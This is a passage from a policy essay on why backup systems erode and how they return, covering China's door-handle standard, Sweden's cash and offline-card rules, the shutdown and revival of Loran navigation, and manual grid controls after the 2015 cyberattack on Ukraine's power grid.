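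Tesla had no leading rival to copy. Bloomberg reported that its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted on electric doors even after people inside the company raised safety concerns. If so, the first large maker to give up the ordinary handle did so because its leader preferred electric doors, and competition at most led other makers to follow.

The speed at which makers develop cars is further evidence of competitive pressure. Chinese companies bring out a new model in roughly half the time older carmakers take. In October 2026 China's industry ministry said that some manufacturers had rushed out models without enough validation, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026). The ministry was arguing for wider powers, and its complaint was about testing in general. Still, a maker in a hurry is less likely to discover that a frightened passenger can't find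 the release.

Competition for buyers may not preserve mechanical door releases, even though they mostly protect the buyer and the buyer's family. Shoppers try the doors in a showroom, where the battery works. They can compare the look of two handles at a glance, but they would have to read the manual to compare the emergency releases.

### What China now requires

The Chinese standard, GB 48001-2026, covers passenger cars, light goods vehicles and multi-purpose trucks. More than 40 carmakers, suppliers and testing bodies helped to draft it over nearly a year, and the government approved it on 28 January 2026. Gasgoo's *Officially Released! Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

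- Outside, each door except the tailgate needs a handle with a mechanical release. If the latch is electric, the mechanical handle must still open the door after testing, without tools. It must also withstand a pull of 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person.
- Inside, each of those doors needs at least one mechanical release that works independently. It must be in plain view with nothing in front of it, and it must have permanent markings and instructions.

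Models submitted for approval from 1 January 2027 must meet all of these requirements except the rule on space for the hand, which they must meet by 1 January 2028. Models already approved have until 1 January 2029, so the old handles may stay on sale in China for two more years.

The standard allows electronic latches and buttons if a mechanical release accompanies them. It also allows semi-hidden handles with a recess at least 6 cm long, 2 cm wide and 2.5 cm deep (Lye, 2026, *China bans hidden door handles from January 1, 2027*). Makers can therefore keep most of the smooth shape and all of the electronics, but they must add a handle that people can see, grip and pull. This suggests that the fallback was never very expensive.

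A standard for new cars does not affect cars already on the road. In August 2026 Tesla and eight other makers recalled about 4.27 million cars in China, nearly 3 million of them Teslas. The Chinese market regulator said the emergency handles inside the recalled Teslas were so close in colour to the surrounding trim that people might not spot them, in a statement quoted in Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026). Tesla's remedy was warning labels and a software update that lowers the windows after an accident.

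The windows also run on electricity, so the update helps only if the power lasts long enough to lower them. Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group in Washington, said the recall would be much less effective than one that changed the mechanism. Changing the mechanism would certainly have cost more than the update. Rebuilding the doors of 3 million cars would also cost far more than fitting a visible lever at the factory, which is consistent with the erosion argument's prediction about fallbacks that have to be restored.

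In October the ministry proposed going further. Its draft would give makers until July 2027 to submit extra safety documents for models already on sale, and could halt production of some hidden-handle designs, according to Potter in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles*.

### Does a rule have to bind everyone?

The Chinese standard applies to all cars sold in China, regardless of who makes them or where, but not to cars sold elsewhere. Once the transition ends, Tesla, BMW and Xiaomi will all have to fit mechanical releases in the cars they sell there, so none of them can lose a Chinese buyer to a rival that omits the releases. A country can therefore keep a fallback in products sold to its own people without the rest of the world agreeing. This is harder when a fallback raises a firm's costs everywhere it competes, which is one reason governments negotiated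 bank capital rules with each other.

Sometimes one market's rule changes products everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on companies around the world. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) sets out its conditions. The market must be too big for firms to abandon, and its government must be willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules must also govern something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, rather than investors' money, which can move elsewhere. Finally, firms must find it cheaper or easier to sell one version worldwide than to make a separate one for the strict market.

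China, the world's largest car market, meets all but the last of these conditions for door handles, and whether it meets the last depends on the maker. As an invented example, suppose that on each car sold outside China the old handle is worth $50 more to the maker than the Chinese one, counting any saving on parts and whatever extra buyers pay for the look, and that designing, testing and producing a second kind of door costs $20 million over the life of the model. The maker gains from having two versions only if it sells more than 400,000 cars outside China. With sales of 100,000, it would do better to fit the Chinese handle everywhere. Large sales elsewhere therefore weaken the effect. Bad publicity could strengthen it, because if buyers come to distrust electronic handles, the $50 shrinks and may disappear.

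Carscoops' *Tesla’s Hidden Door Handle Drama Could Change Every New Car In America* (2026) argues that building one door to the strictest rule is cheaper than building two versions. BMW has nevertheless made two versions for its iX3. The Chinese model has semi-enclosed handles, two power supplies for the doors and a mechanical backup, while the global model keeps handles that retract into the door. BMW was already building a longer body for Chinese customers, which probably made a different handle cheaper to add.

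BMW Group also plans to sell the longer car in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. Buyers there will get the mechanical release, whatever their own governments require, because their cars share a design with China's. But high tariffs and a ban on certain Chinese technology keep nearly all cars made in China out of the United States, and most cars sold in China are made locally. A maker that supplies the two countries from separate factories can more easily give their cars different doors.

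Tesla's reasons are less clear. It announced its redesign after Bloomberg's reporting and a US investigation, and while China was drafting its standard, so any of these could have prompted it. Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Tesla was shipping a mechanical fix on cars in China, while American owners had none.

Countries without a rule could thus become outlets for designs that China no longer accepts, and this has raised a fear of dumping in Australia. Smy reports that the head of ANCAP, which independently rates new-car safety in Australia and New Zealand, wants both countries to adopt China's requirements. BMW's two versions show that the fear is reasonable, but so far BMW has only continued to sell an existing design abroad, which falls short of sending rejected stock to markets with weaker rules.

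### Governments that may follow

A rule can also spread because other governments copy it. Hong Kong, which writes its own vehicle rules, has moved to ban new electric cars whose handles work only electronically. In the United States, NHTSA agreed in July 2026 to start work on a rule for all new vehicles, in response to a petition from a Silicon Valley engineer. It has not committed to issuing one, and Brooks told Bloomberg that he did not expect makers to have to comply before 2030, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would require manual releases and a way for rescuers to get in. American deaths and lawsuits would explain both US steps even if China had done nothing.

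European regulators have been slower to act on existing cars. San Vicente's *Contrairement à la Chine, l'Europe n'impose pas de rappel à Tesla* (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, which approves Teslas for sale in the European Union, said in August 2026 that it planned no recall like China's. New cars could get stronger protection. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) reports that on 4 November three committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules requiring doors to open mechanically from inside and outside in an emergency. The full Parliament was due to vote in December on its position for negotiations with national governments.

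Pressure to keep cars cheap nearly worked against the door requirement. The same package began with a plan to help small electric cars made in Europe by freezing their safety standards for ten years. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, warned in a briefing that the freeze could prevent the EU from requiring mechanical door releases on those cars, and called it "a dereliction of duty" towards people outside the vehicle as well (ETSC, 2026). The committees' text supports small European cars and includes the door requirement, so lawmakers who wanted cheaper cars did not have to give up the release to get them.

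## Cash and offline card payments in Sweden

China could restore the mechanical door release by changing how manufacturers build new cars. Cash is harder to restore because it is useful only while shops accept it, banks take it back from shops, and customers carry it. In Sweden, all three declined for years without anyone deciding to abolish cash. On 1 July 2026, a new law took effect requiring grocers and pharmacies to accept cash. On the same day, banks and retailers expanded another fallback, card payments that work without a data connection.

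### How cash fell out of use

In 2025, only 5% of Swedes had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The share in the bank's surveys was 10% in 2023 and 40% fifteen years ago. The share is similarly low in Denmark (8%) and Norway (2%), while cash is still the most common way to pay in shops in the euro area.

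Customers started the move away from cash. Cards became easier and cheaper to use, and Swish, a phone service that transfers money instantly between bank accounts, largely replaced cash between private individuals. The cost of handling cash did not fall in proportion to its use, because a shop has to stock its tills with change and get its takings to a bank however little cash comes in. As an invented example, suppose this costs a shop SEK 1,500 a month and the shop makes 5,000 sales a month. Each cash payment then costs SEK 0.75 to handle if 40% of customers pay cash, but SEK 6 if only 5% do.

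The shop then has a reason to refuse cash, which gives customers a reason to stop carrying it. The government bill behind the new law, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (Regeringen, 2026), describes this feedback and cites a 2023 survey that supports it. Just under a third of respondents had cut their use of cash, mainly because few places accepted it and digital payment was easy. By 2025, about one in three people who had wanted to pay cash in a shop had been refused.

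Between 2017 and 2024, the number of bank counters where businesses could deposit their takings fell by about 85%. Banks increasingly relied on deposit machines, which take no coins and accept only about SEK 500 to 1,000 a day, too little for many shops. Loomis, a security company, bought a competitor in 2020 and became the only firm that collects takings from shops commercially. Shops that had stopped accepting cash gave the risk of robbery as their main reason, followed by the time cash took and the difficulty of depositing it.

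A shop that refuses cash saves on handling costs, but other people bear most of the harm. Customers have one less place to spend banknotes, and the shops that still take cash have to split the cost of the collection vans among fewer businesses. The hospitals that shared a pool of nurses in the earlier example had the same problem.

Rivalry between shops explains little of this decline, since their main reasons for dropping cash don't depend on what competitors do. Rivalry may even have slowed it. Firms told the Riksbank that they accept cash mostly because customers ask for it, and grocers, which serve nearly everyone, kept accepting it though no law required them to. In *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026), a survey by the Swedish retail federation Svensk Handel, 95% of grocers took cash in April 2026, the same share as in 2020. Among shops selling things people buy less often,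 such as clothes and electronics, the share fell from 88% to 75%.

### The minimum service that banks had to keep

Parliament had already tried to protect cash by regulating banks. Since January 2021, the six largest banks have had to ensure that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres by road from a place to withdraw cash. They have met this target every year, but the number of such places still fell by about a fifth between 2020 and 2025. An official inquiry concluded that the banks had reduced their services towards the lowest level the law allowed.

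A distance target does little to preserve capacity in cities, where one machine can meet the target for a whole district. The Swedish telecoms regulator, which supervises cash services, calculated that 838 machines in the three largest cities could close without breaking the rules.

The weakness became visible in 2025, when Bankomat, a cash-machine company that the large banks own jointly, took over its own cash transport from Loomis. At times between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were out of service, and some counties had only one or a few working. Cash became much harder to get, but according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*, the banks still met the withdrawal target, largely because the official count includes the tills of ICA supermarkets. Only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if the shop has enough cash in the till.

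### How a card payment works offline

A shop's card terminal normally sends the details of a purchase to an acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the shop. The acquirer passes them to the card issuer, usually the customer's bank, which checks the account and approves the purchase. If the data connection fails, the issuer cannot check the account.

An offline payment moves the approval to the chip in the card. Riksbank's *Offline payments* sets out the steps:

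1. The customer inserts the physical card into the terminal and enters the PIN.
2. The chip approves the purchase, up to a certain amount, without contacting the bank.
3. The terminal stores the transaction.
4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the transaction to the acquirer, which pays the shop. The issuer takes the money from the customer's account and pays the acquirer.

The customer's account may be empty by the time an offline payment is processed. In March 2025 the technology was largely ready, but banks and shops had not settled who would bear this credit risk, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025*. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* reports that they later agreed the card issuer would bear it for purchases up to a set amount, known as the floor limit, so a shop can accept these payments without worrying about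 the customer's balance.

The chip also limits the total a customer can spend offline, which stops someone with no money from making one small purchase after another. Under the agreement, issuers aim to set this limit on new cards high enough to cover at least a week of a household's essential shopping. Shops need terminals that can store transactions for up to seven days, according to the Swedish version of the memo, *Utökade möjligheter att genomföra kortbetalningar offline i Sverige* (Riksbank).

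Offline cards protect against a lost connection but not a power cut, because the terminal needs electricity. Cash can work without a connection or electricity, although it depends on the shop's tills. Since an IT attack disrupted the Coop supermarket chain in 2021, grocers have asked for cash-register rules to be more flexible in a crisis. In a Riksbank survey, small firms most often named cash and Swish as their alternatives if the internet failed, but Swish also needs an internet connection.

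The card could weaken as an offline fallback, much as cash did. The share of people who used a phone service such as Apple Pay for their latest shop purchase doubled from 9% in 2023 to 18% in 2025. Phone payments do not work under the offline scheme, and someone who always pays by phone may forget the PIN or leave the card at home. Like the Tesla passenger who has never used the emergency lever, that person may discover the problem only when the usual method fails.

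### From the inquiry to the start in July 2026

In January 2024, the minister for financial markets ordered an inquiry into cash, which reported in December that year. The inquiry estimated that 5% to 10% of the population needed help with electronic payments or depended on cash. It proposed requiring grocers, pharmacies and public bodies to accept cash, and requiring large banks to help shops get change and deposit their takings.

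Work on offline card payments went ahead separately. On 3 October 2025 the Riksbank, card issuers, card networks, acquirers and retailers agreed to make these payments possible for food, medicine and fuel by 1 July 2026. Many joined voluntarily. The Riksbank's emergency rules covered some participants "but far from all", its governor, Erik Thedéen, said in *Offline card payments should be possible no later than 1 July 2026* (2025).

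The scheme started on time and covers disruptions of up to seven days. Seven card issuers had joined, along with Visa, Mastercard and the main grocery and pharmacy groups, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). A Swedish bank has less reason to stay out of this agreement than the firms in the earlier automation model had to break theirs. A bank that stayed out would avoid some bad debts, but its customers might be unable to buy food during an outage. The Riksbank also led the work, monitors it and is considering whether to extend its binding rules to more companies from January 2027.

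The Riksbank now advises households to keep about SEK 1,000 in cash per adult, enough for roughly a week of essential purchases. It also asks people to use cash regularly, to keep the system running and to stay able to recognise genuine notes, according to another chapter of the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*. That request addresses the feedback directly, but it relies on people choosing a less convenient way to pay, mostly for others' benefit.

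### What the law requires of shops

*Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires grocers and pharmacies to accept cash wherever they have a staffed till. The duty covers everything they sell, for payments of up to a tenth of the price base amount, an official index figure. That limit was SEK 5,730 at the 2024 level. A customer may use no more than 25 coins.

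A shop is exempt if accepting cash would make it impossible to keep the premises safe, or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close. A shop may also refuse an individual cash payment for an acceptable reason, such as a full till or suspected money laundering. The law does not apply to kiosks, petrol-station shops, wholesalers, online pharmacies or grocers that have only self-service checkouts.

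Nobody enforces the duty to accept cash, because the law provides for no supervisor or penalties. It also gives customers no right to pay cash if a shop refuses. The Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that reviews bills, called the duty ineffective, and also unnecessary because nearly all the shops it covered already took cash. The government replied that it wanted to act before acceptance fell, since restoring it later would probably cost shops more than keeping it.

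The bill requires banks to provide places throughout the country where consumers can deposit cash, and banks that fall short can be fined. Banks have a weaker duty to offer businesses suitable services for change and takings, which the regulator can supervise but not enforce with fines. The inquiry had proposed capping the fees for these services, but the government dropped the caps after objections from Loomis, the banks and others.

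### Retailers' objections

In its response to the inquiry, *Promemorian Kontantutredningen* (Svensk Handel, 2025), the retail federation argued that shops should remain free to choose how customers pay, but called the proposed duty on grocers and pharmacies reasonable. Its main worry was rising costs. It estimated that cash made up 6% to 7% of purchases, and a smaller share of turnover because people mostly used it for small sums. The federation argued that the state should help fund any services it required that could not pay for themselves.

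In some shops, only 2% to 3% of payments were in cash. Svensk Dagligvaruhandel, the grocers' association, argued in *Remiss avseende Kontantutredningen* (2025) that at that level it became questionable whether to keep accepting cash. It also warned that rural shops might eventually close if they could not get change and deposit their takings safely. It supported the proposal, provided that the law took staff safety into account.

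Neither organisation estimated the cost of the duty in kronor. The inquiry's proposed fee caps give a rough idea of the costs it thought tolerable. They were 1% of the sum for deposits at shared automated points, 2% for other deposit services, and the higher of SEK 150 or 5% for buying change. Under the last cap, a shop buying SEK 3,000 of change would pay at most 5%, but one buying SEK 1,000 could pay 15%, so the fee would be proportionally highest for shops with few cash customers.

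Small firms have complained about such costs too. In *Kontanthanteringens effekter för företagare*, a survey by the small-business federation Företagarna, 39% of respondents said handling cash caused problems for their business. The main complaints included high fees for buying and exchanging cash, security risks, and banks that would not take cash. Finansinspektionen, the financial supervisor, opposed the duty partly because the inquiry had not properly examined its costs. The supervisor thought some food shops and pharmacies might choose to close.

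### War or exclusion

Fear of war and sabotage explains the offline card agreement better than concern for people without access to digital payments, since offline card payments don't help people who have no card. Thedéen linked the work to the worsening security situation around Sweden, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*.

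The cash law has a more mixed origin. The duty on banks took effect a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so concern about access to cash came first. While the bill was before parliament, the minister for public administration, Erik Slottner, said a key reason for it was that older people were being excluded, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Fakti.bg. The bill relies on both arguments.

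The law's coverage is also better explained by concern about exclusion than by preparation for war. The Riksbank wanted the duty to include staffed petrol stations, because fuel would be essential in a crisis, and the armed forces favoured a general duty on everyone. The government limited the duty to the goods people most need in daily life. Parliament then asked the government to look into covering some public services, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved*.

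The war in Ukraine still probably helped get the law passed. People had struggled without cash for years while shops remained free to refuse it. The share of Swedes who disliked the decline of cash rose from 36% in 2022 to almost half in 2023 and stayed there, which the Riksbank thinks may reflect greater awareness of crises after the invasion. Finansinspektionen argued that some people who depend on cash would gain more from simpler digital tools. If so, preparedness is the stronger reason to keep cash, even though the exclusion of people who depend on it did more to determine which shops the law covers.

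### Whether the rule puts Swedish shops at a disadvantage

A national rule covers nearly all of a grocer's competitors, because a grocer competes mostly with other shops in the same town. Foreign chains such as Lidl must accept cash in their Swedish shops on the same terms as local chains.

The cost per sale is also likely to be small. In the invented example above, each cash payment costs SEK 6 to handle, but the shop's total of SEK 1,500 comes to only SEK 0.30 per sale when spread over all 5,000 sales. The government expected the duty to cause shops no extra cost and not to affect competition. That is plausible for now, since most shops only have to continue what they were doing. But Regelrådet, a state body that reviews how new rules affect business, found in its *Yttrande över promemorian Kontantutredningen* that the inquiry's assessment did not meet the official requirements, partly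 because of how it described the firms affected.

Online sellers are the main competitors outside the rule. In 2025, 80% of Swedes had shopped online in the past month, and online shops don't have the cost of handling cash. But physical shops already bore this cost voluntarily before the law, so it has not yet put them at a new disadvantage. The law will face more pressure if cash falls to 2% or 3% of payments at most grocers, the level at which their association said shops begin to question accepting it. A grocer that wanted to stop taking cash could then replace its last staffed till with self-service checkouts, and the duty would no longer apply.

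## Backups to satellite navigation and remote grid control

Fear of war probably helped to protect cash in Sweden, and it matters even more for two other fallbacks, ground-based radio navigation and hand-operated power switches. An enemy, unlike a business rival, can deliberately cause the failure that a fallback guards against, and can choose the worst moment to do so. Competition between states might therefore hurt those that drop their fallbacks, whereas the erosion argument implies that it hurts those that keep them. The United States closed its ground-based navigation system in 2010, while Russia and China kept theirs. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it by hand.

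### How Loran fixes a position

Loran (long range navigation) is a network of ground-based radio transmitters that dates from the Second World War. In Loran-C, several stations send out pulses in a fixed sequence, and a ship's receiver measures the difference between their arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the pulse from station B arrives 100 microseconds later than the pulse from station A, after allowing for the planned gap between them, the ship is about 30 kilometres further from B than from A. All the points that fit this difference lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third station gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross.

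Enhanced Loran, or eLoran, ties every transmitter to a common clock, so a receiver can combine signals from all the stations in range. It also broadcasts corrections for local errors. According to *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009), it can place a ship to within 10 to 20 metres at a harbour entrance and give the time to within 50 nanoseconds. Phone networks need accurate time to keep their equipment synchronised, and many get it from GPS. Unlike GPS, eLoran does not give altitude.

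Loran is harder to jam than GPS because its signal is much stronger at the receiver. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, and its signal is roughly what a 500-watt transmitter would produce if it radiated equally in all directions. Since signals weaken with the square of distance, a one-watt jammer a kilometre away produces a signal about 800,000 times as strong. The signal from a one-megawatt Loran station 500 kilometres away, ignoring losses over the ground, is four times as strong as the jammer's. Radiating even one watt at Loran's frequency is also difficult, because the waves are three kilometres long and an antenna small enough to carry wastes nearly all the power fed into it.

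A determined enemy could still build a jammer big enough to block eLoran, or bomb its transmitters. The RNT Foundation, a US charity that campaigns for backups to GPS, concedes that calling eLoran "jamming-proof" is an overstatement.

### Why the United States switched it off

Two years before the shutdown, the US government had chosen eLoran as the national backup to GPS. In a 2006 review for the Department of Transportation, Parkinson and colleagues had unanimously recommended finishing eLoran and keeping it for 20 years. Bradford Parkinson had led the development of GPS, so he was unlikely to be biased toward the older system. In February 2008 the Department of Homeland Security announced in *Statement from DHS Press Secretary Laura Keehhner* that work on eLoran would begin. The Bush administration's 2009 budget proposal included $34.5 million and 294 posts for the change to eLoran, according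 to Inside GNSS's *President’s 2009 Budget Proposal Directs DHS to Implement eLORAN*.

The Obama administration reversed the decision. The Office of Management and Budget's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* called Loran-C obsolete and estimated that closing it would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. It argued that Loran served only a small group of long-time users and, in its current state, could not back up GPS. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) reported that Homeland Security now called the system antiquated but was still assessing whether the country needed a backup.

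The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) describes two conditions Congress placed on the closure. The Coast Guard had to certify that ending the signal would not harm safety at sea, and Homeland Security had to certify that the country did not need Loran as a backup to GPS. Both did so, and the Coast Guard ended the main broadcast on 8 February 2010. Five stations kept broadcasting for a time under agreements with Canada and Russia.

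The administration was right that the unfinished Loran system could not back up GPS. Upgrades were about 70% complete after $159 million of spending, and Parkinson and colleagues estimated that $143 million more would finish the job, including four new transmitters. Running the network cost $37 million a year, which automation could cut to about $20 million. Dismantling it would cost $146 million, about three-quarters of the claimed five-year saving of $190 million. *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, called that saving dubious because it left out the costs of shutdown, demolition and site cleanup.

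That objection is fair, but keeping Loran would only have postponed the cost of dismantling it. The stations also had a $289 million backlog of repairs, mostly in Alaska, although Parkinson and colleagues thought that moving two Alaskan transmitters might avoid the most expensive repairs. Closing Loran saved money in the long run, but much less in the first five years than the budget suggested.

Loran also lacked an agency with a strong reason to defend it. Pilots, ships, phone companies and emergency services could all benefit from a backup, but only the Coast Guard's parent department paid for Loran. Most of the agencies and user groups that Parkinson's team consulted reported having some backup for their own purposes. Aircraft had radio beacons and ships had buoys and harbour pilots, for example, but delivery firms that tracked goods by GPS had no identified backup.

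Years of indecision had also kept the number of users small. Parkinson and colleagues warned that manufacturers would not make receivers, and users would not buy them, until the government committed to the system. The administration could then cite the small number of users as a reason to close it. Cash declined in Sweden through a similar feedback loop.

eLoran might have been more dependable than most manual fallbacks because users would not have to remember a second method under stress. A combined receiver would switch to eLoran automatically when GPS failed and show the position on the same screen. Professional navigators who rely on GPS get little practice with buoys, radar and beacons, and Parkinson's team found that some of these skills had declined.

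### The countries that kept their transmitters

Canada also ended its Loran service in 2010, and most European transmitters closed by the end of 2015. Britain kept a station for its time signal, but a single station cannot fix a position, so a country that relies on its neighbours' transmitters loses the navigation service when those close. The lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland had chosen eLoran as their automatic backup to GPS before Parkinson and colleagues reported.

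Loran services continued in China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users*. Russia and China have their own satellite navigation systems, so they could have closed their ground transmitters for the same reason as the United States. There is no sign that keeping them weakened either country militarily or economically. The sums are too small to have much effect, as the American system cost $37 million a year, about a thousandth of one per cent of federal spending.

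It is harder to show that these countries have gained from Loran. Jamming and spoofing (sending false signals that make a receiver report the wrong position) have become common near war zones and shipping chokepoints. Inside GNSS describes severe interference in the Strait of Hormuz and some at Bab al-Mandeb, at the southern end of the Red Sea. The Saudi network may reach both places well enough for navigation, but ships need a Loran receiver to use it. Maritime experts were still evaluating the idea in 2026, so the surviving transmitters are so far mainly a potential backup for shipping.

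Supporters also argue that a backup discourages attacks, because jamming GPS achieves little if everyone can carry on without it. Parkinson and colleagues listed this deterrence among eLoran's benefits but did not measure it. Deterrence would work only if most of the likely victims had eLoran receivers. Shipowners would benefit if jamming stopped whether or not they had bought a receiver, so they have less reason to buy one. Even if merchant ships could navigate without GPS, armies that jam it to throw off drones and missiles would have little reason to stop.

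### Britain's return to eLoran

Official documents confirm that Britain is rebuilding a national Loran system, though much of the commentary on Loran comes from its advocates. In October 2023 the government promised to develop a proposal for one. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers, described the aim of an initial service by the start of 2028 and a full one by 2030. It estimated that the contract would run from April 2027 to December 2030, but made no firm commitment to any of these dates.

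A later British paper for the International Maritime Organization, quoted in Inside GNSS, gives a slower timetable. Funding is in place for full navigation services in England, Wales, the English Channel and the southern approaches by 2030, and for coverage of Scotland, Ireland and the North Sea from 2032. Britain plans four transmission sites in addition to its existing time signal. The paper says the dates may move earlier because France is joining the effort.

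In May 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced a separate £6 million contract for a group led by the defence company QinetiQ to develop an eLoran system that troops can carry to a war zone and set up there. The RNT Foundation's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech* (2026), which reproduces the government's release, gives April 2028 as the target for a deployable system. The project was still in its assessment phase when the contract was announced.

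British officials want a backup for several reasons. Britain added the loss of GPS to its national risk register in 2012 because severe solar storms can disrupt satellite signals across a wide area. Official slides in the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *Resilient PNT* (2026) also list hostile acts and system failure, and put the cost of a week's disruption at £7.4 billion. Even if such a week came only once a century, a backup that prevented half the damage would save an average of £37 million a year.

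According to the same slides, the Treasury has approved more than £450 million for navigation and timing projects between 2025 and 2030. That total also covers other work, such as monitoring interference, so the cost of rebuilding Loran cannot be worked out from it. Parkinson's team expected Loran to cost much more to restore than to keep, which is consistent with the erosion argument, but the British figures are not detailed enough to confirm or refute that expectation.

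Interest has spread beyond Britain. In March 2026, officials from Britain, France and South Korea chaired a 14-country conference on eLoran at the European Space Agency's technical centre in the Netherlands (ESA, 2026). Germany's armed forces tested a portable system in 2025. Rivalry between states has thus helped to revive a fallback that most of these governments had abandoned when tensions were lower.

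### The attack on Ukraine's power companies

Circuit breakers at substations connect and disconnect the power lines that supply each district. Staff once had to operate them on site. Many utilities now operate them from a control room, using software that also shows the state of the network. This saves labour and time, but an intruder who takes over the software can cut power to a whole region.

That happened on 23 December 2015 to three regional power companies in Ukraine. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre produced with the SANS Institute, a security training firm, reconstructs the attack:

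1. The attackers emailed Word and Excel files to office staff. Anyone who opened a file and enabled its macros installed malicious software.
2. They stole passwords and used them to move from the office network to the control network. They had access for more than six months and learned how each company's system worked.
3. On the day, they took over the operators' controls and opened breakers at 27 or more substations.
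4. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely even if they got their computers back. They also wiped computers and flooded at least one call centre with calls.

Operators at one company watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves as the breakers opened. The companies then took the control system offline and sent engineers to the substations, who restored power within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations by hand.

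They could do this because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, as E&E News reported. The controls were left over from old equipment, not kept as a deliberate safeguard, so they do not count as a retained inefficiency. The case is therefore no evidence that competing states or firms choose to keep manual fallbacks. It does show that a manual fallback can be valuable if there are people who can use it. A US homeland security official credited crews who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

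Automation had contributed to the danger. E-ISAC observed that the three companies were particularly interesting targets because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely, though the attackers' reasons for choosing them are uncertain. E-ISAC rated the outage's national impact as low because it affected a small share of Ukraine's consumers for a few hours. The outage would probably have lasted much longer without manual controls, because the attackers had destroyed the normal means of recovery.

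The quick recovery did not deter another cyberattack, which cut about 200 megawatts of supply in Kyiv in December 2016. One repeat is weak evidence about deterrence in general, but it suggests that an enemy may attack a target even when it knows the target can recover.

### An American study of manual controls

In June 2016, drawing on Ukraine's experience with older equipment, Senator Angus King and three colleagues introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which proposed research into simpler technology that could protect the most critical parts of the grid. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) explains that the attack on Ukraine's grid could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. A 2017 Senate version of the bill listed analog and non-digital control systems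 and physical controls among the things to test.

Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill* describes a proposed device that Idaho National Laboratory called a "disrupter". It would place a simple physical barrier between the digital network and a critical machine, so that an attacker would have to go to the site to do any damage. The idea drew on an earlier paper by three security specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, who recommended putting more people and non-programmable controls at the most vital points. They recalled a worker named Fred, who used to sleep at his substation and would change a setting when told to.

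Engineers and security firms raised several objections:

- **Cost and skills.** Gib Sorebo of the contractor Leidos told FCW (2016) that a large retrofit could be expensive and might require utilities to hire people with skills that automation had made less common. It could also leave operators less able to see what was happening on the grid. He favoured protecting only a few critical elements.
- **Distance.** A US official responsible for the security of industrial controls said that manual operation was easier in one small region than for a utility scattered across several states.
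- **Lost functions.** Rob Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, warned that analog devices would interfere with newer tasks such as managing renewable power.
- **Better alternatives.** Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, considered a return to analog an admission of defeat and wanted better digital defences.

Nobody estimated the price of the retrofit, so these objections don't show that the fallback would cost more than it was worth. Some critics also had a commercial interest. In FedScoop's *Experts call energy infrastructure cybersecurity bill ‘shortsighted’*, Eli Mahal, an executive at a security software company, said the benefits of connected systems, including better profit margins, were "too good to ignore". The objection about skills is harder to dismiss, because a hand-operated breaker is useless if the nearest person who can work it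 is hours away. Utilities might not be able to borrow such people. They lend each other crews after storms, since repairing lines is much the same job everywhere, but government advisers warned that sharing crews would be much harder after a cyberattack.

Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of a defence law. The committee's bill had authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Utilities could choose whether to take part, and the bill gave no agency power to issue new regulations, so it supported research without requiring utilities to keep or restore manual controls.

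The resulting task force brought together 35 organisations. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists 20 new categories of security weakness, model designs for control systems, a searchable guide to more than 75 standards and a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing equipment from the start to limit the damage a cyberattack can do, with or without manual controls. The department's page on the task force still lists the programme's final report as "coming soon". None of the published products is a manual control installed at a working utility. The Act produced useful guidance for engineers, but Ukraine's advantage in 2015 was equipment already in place and people who knew how to use it.

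### Budgets or rivals

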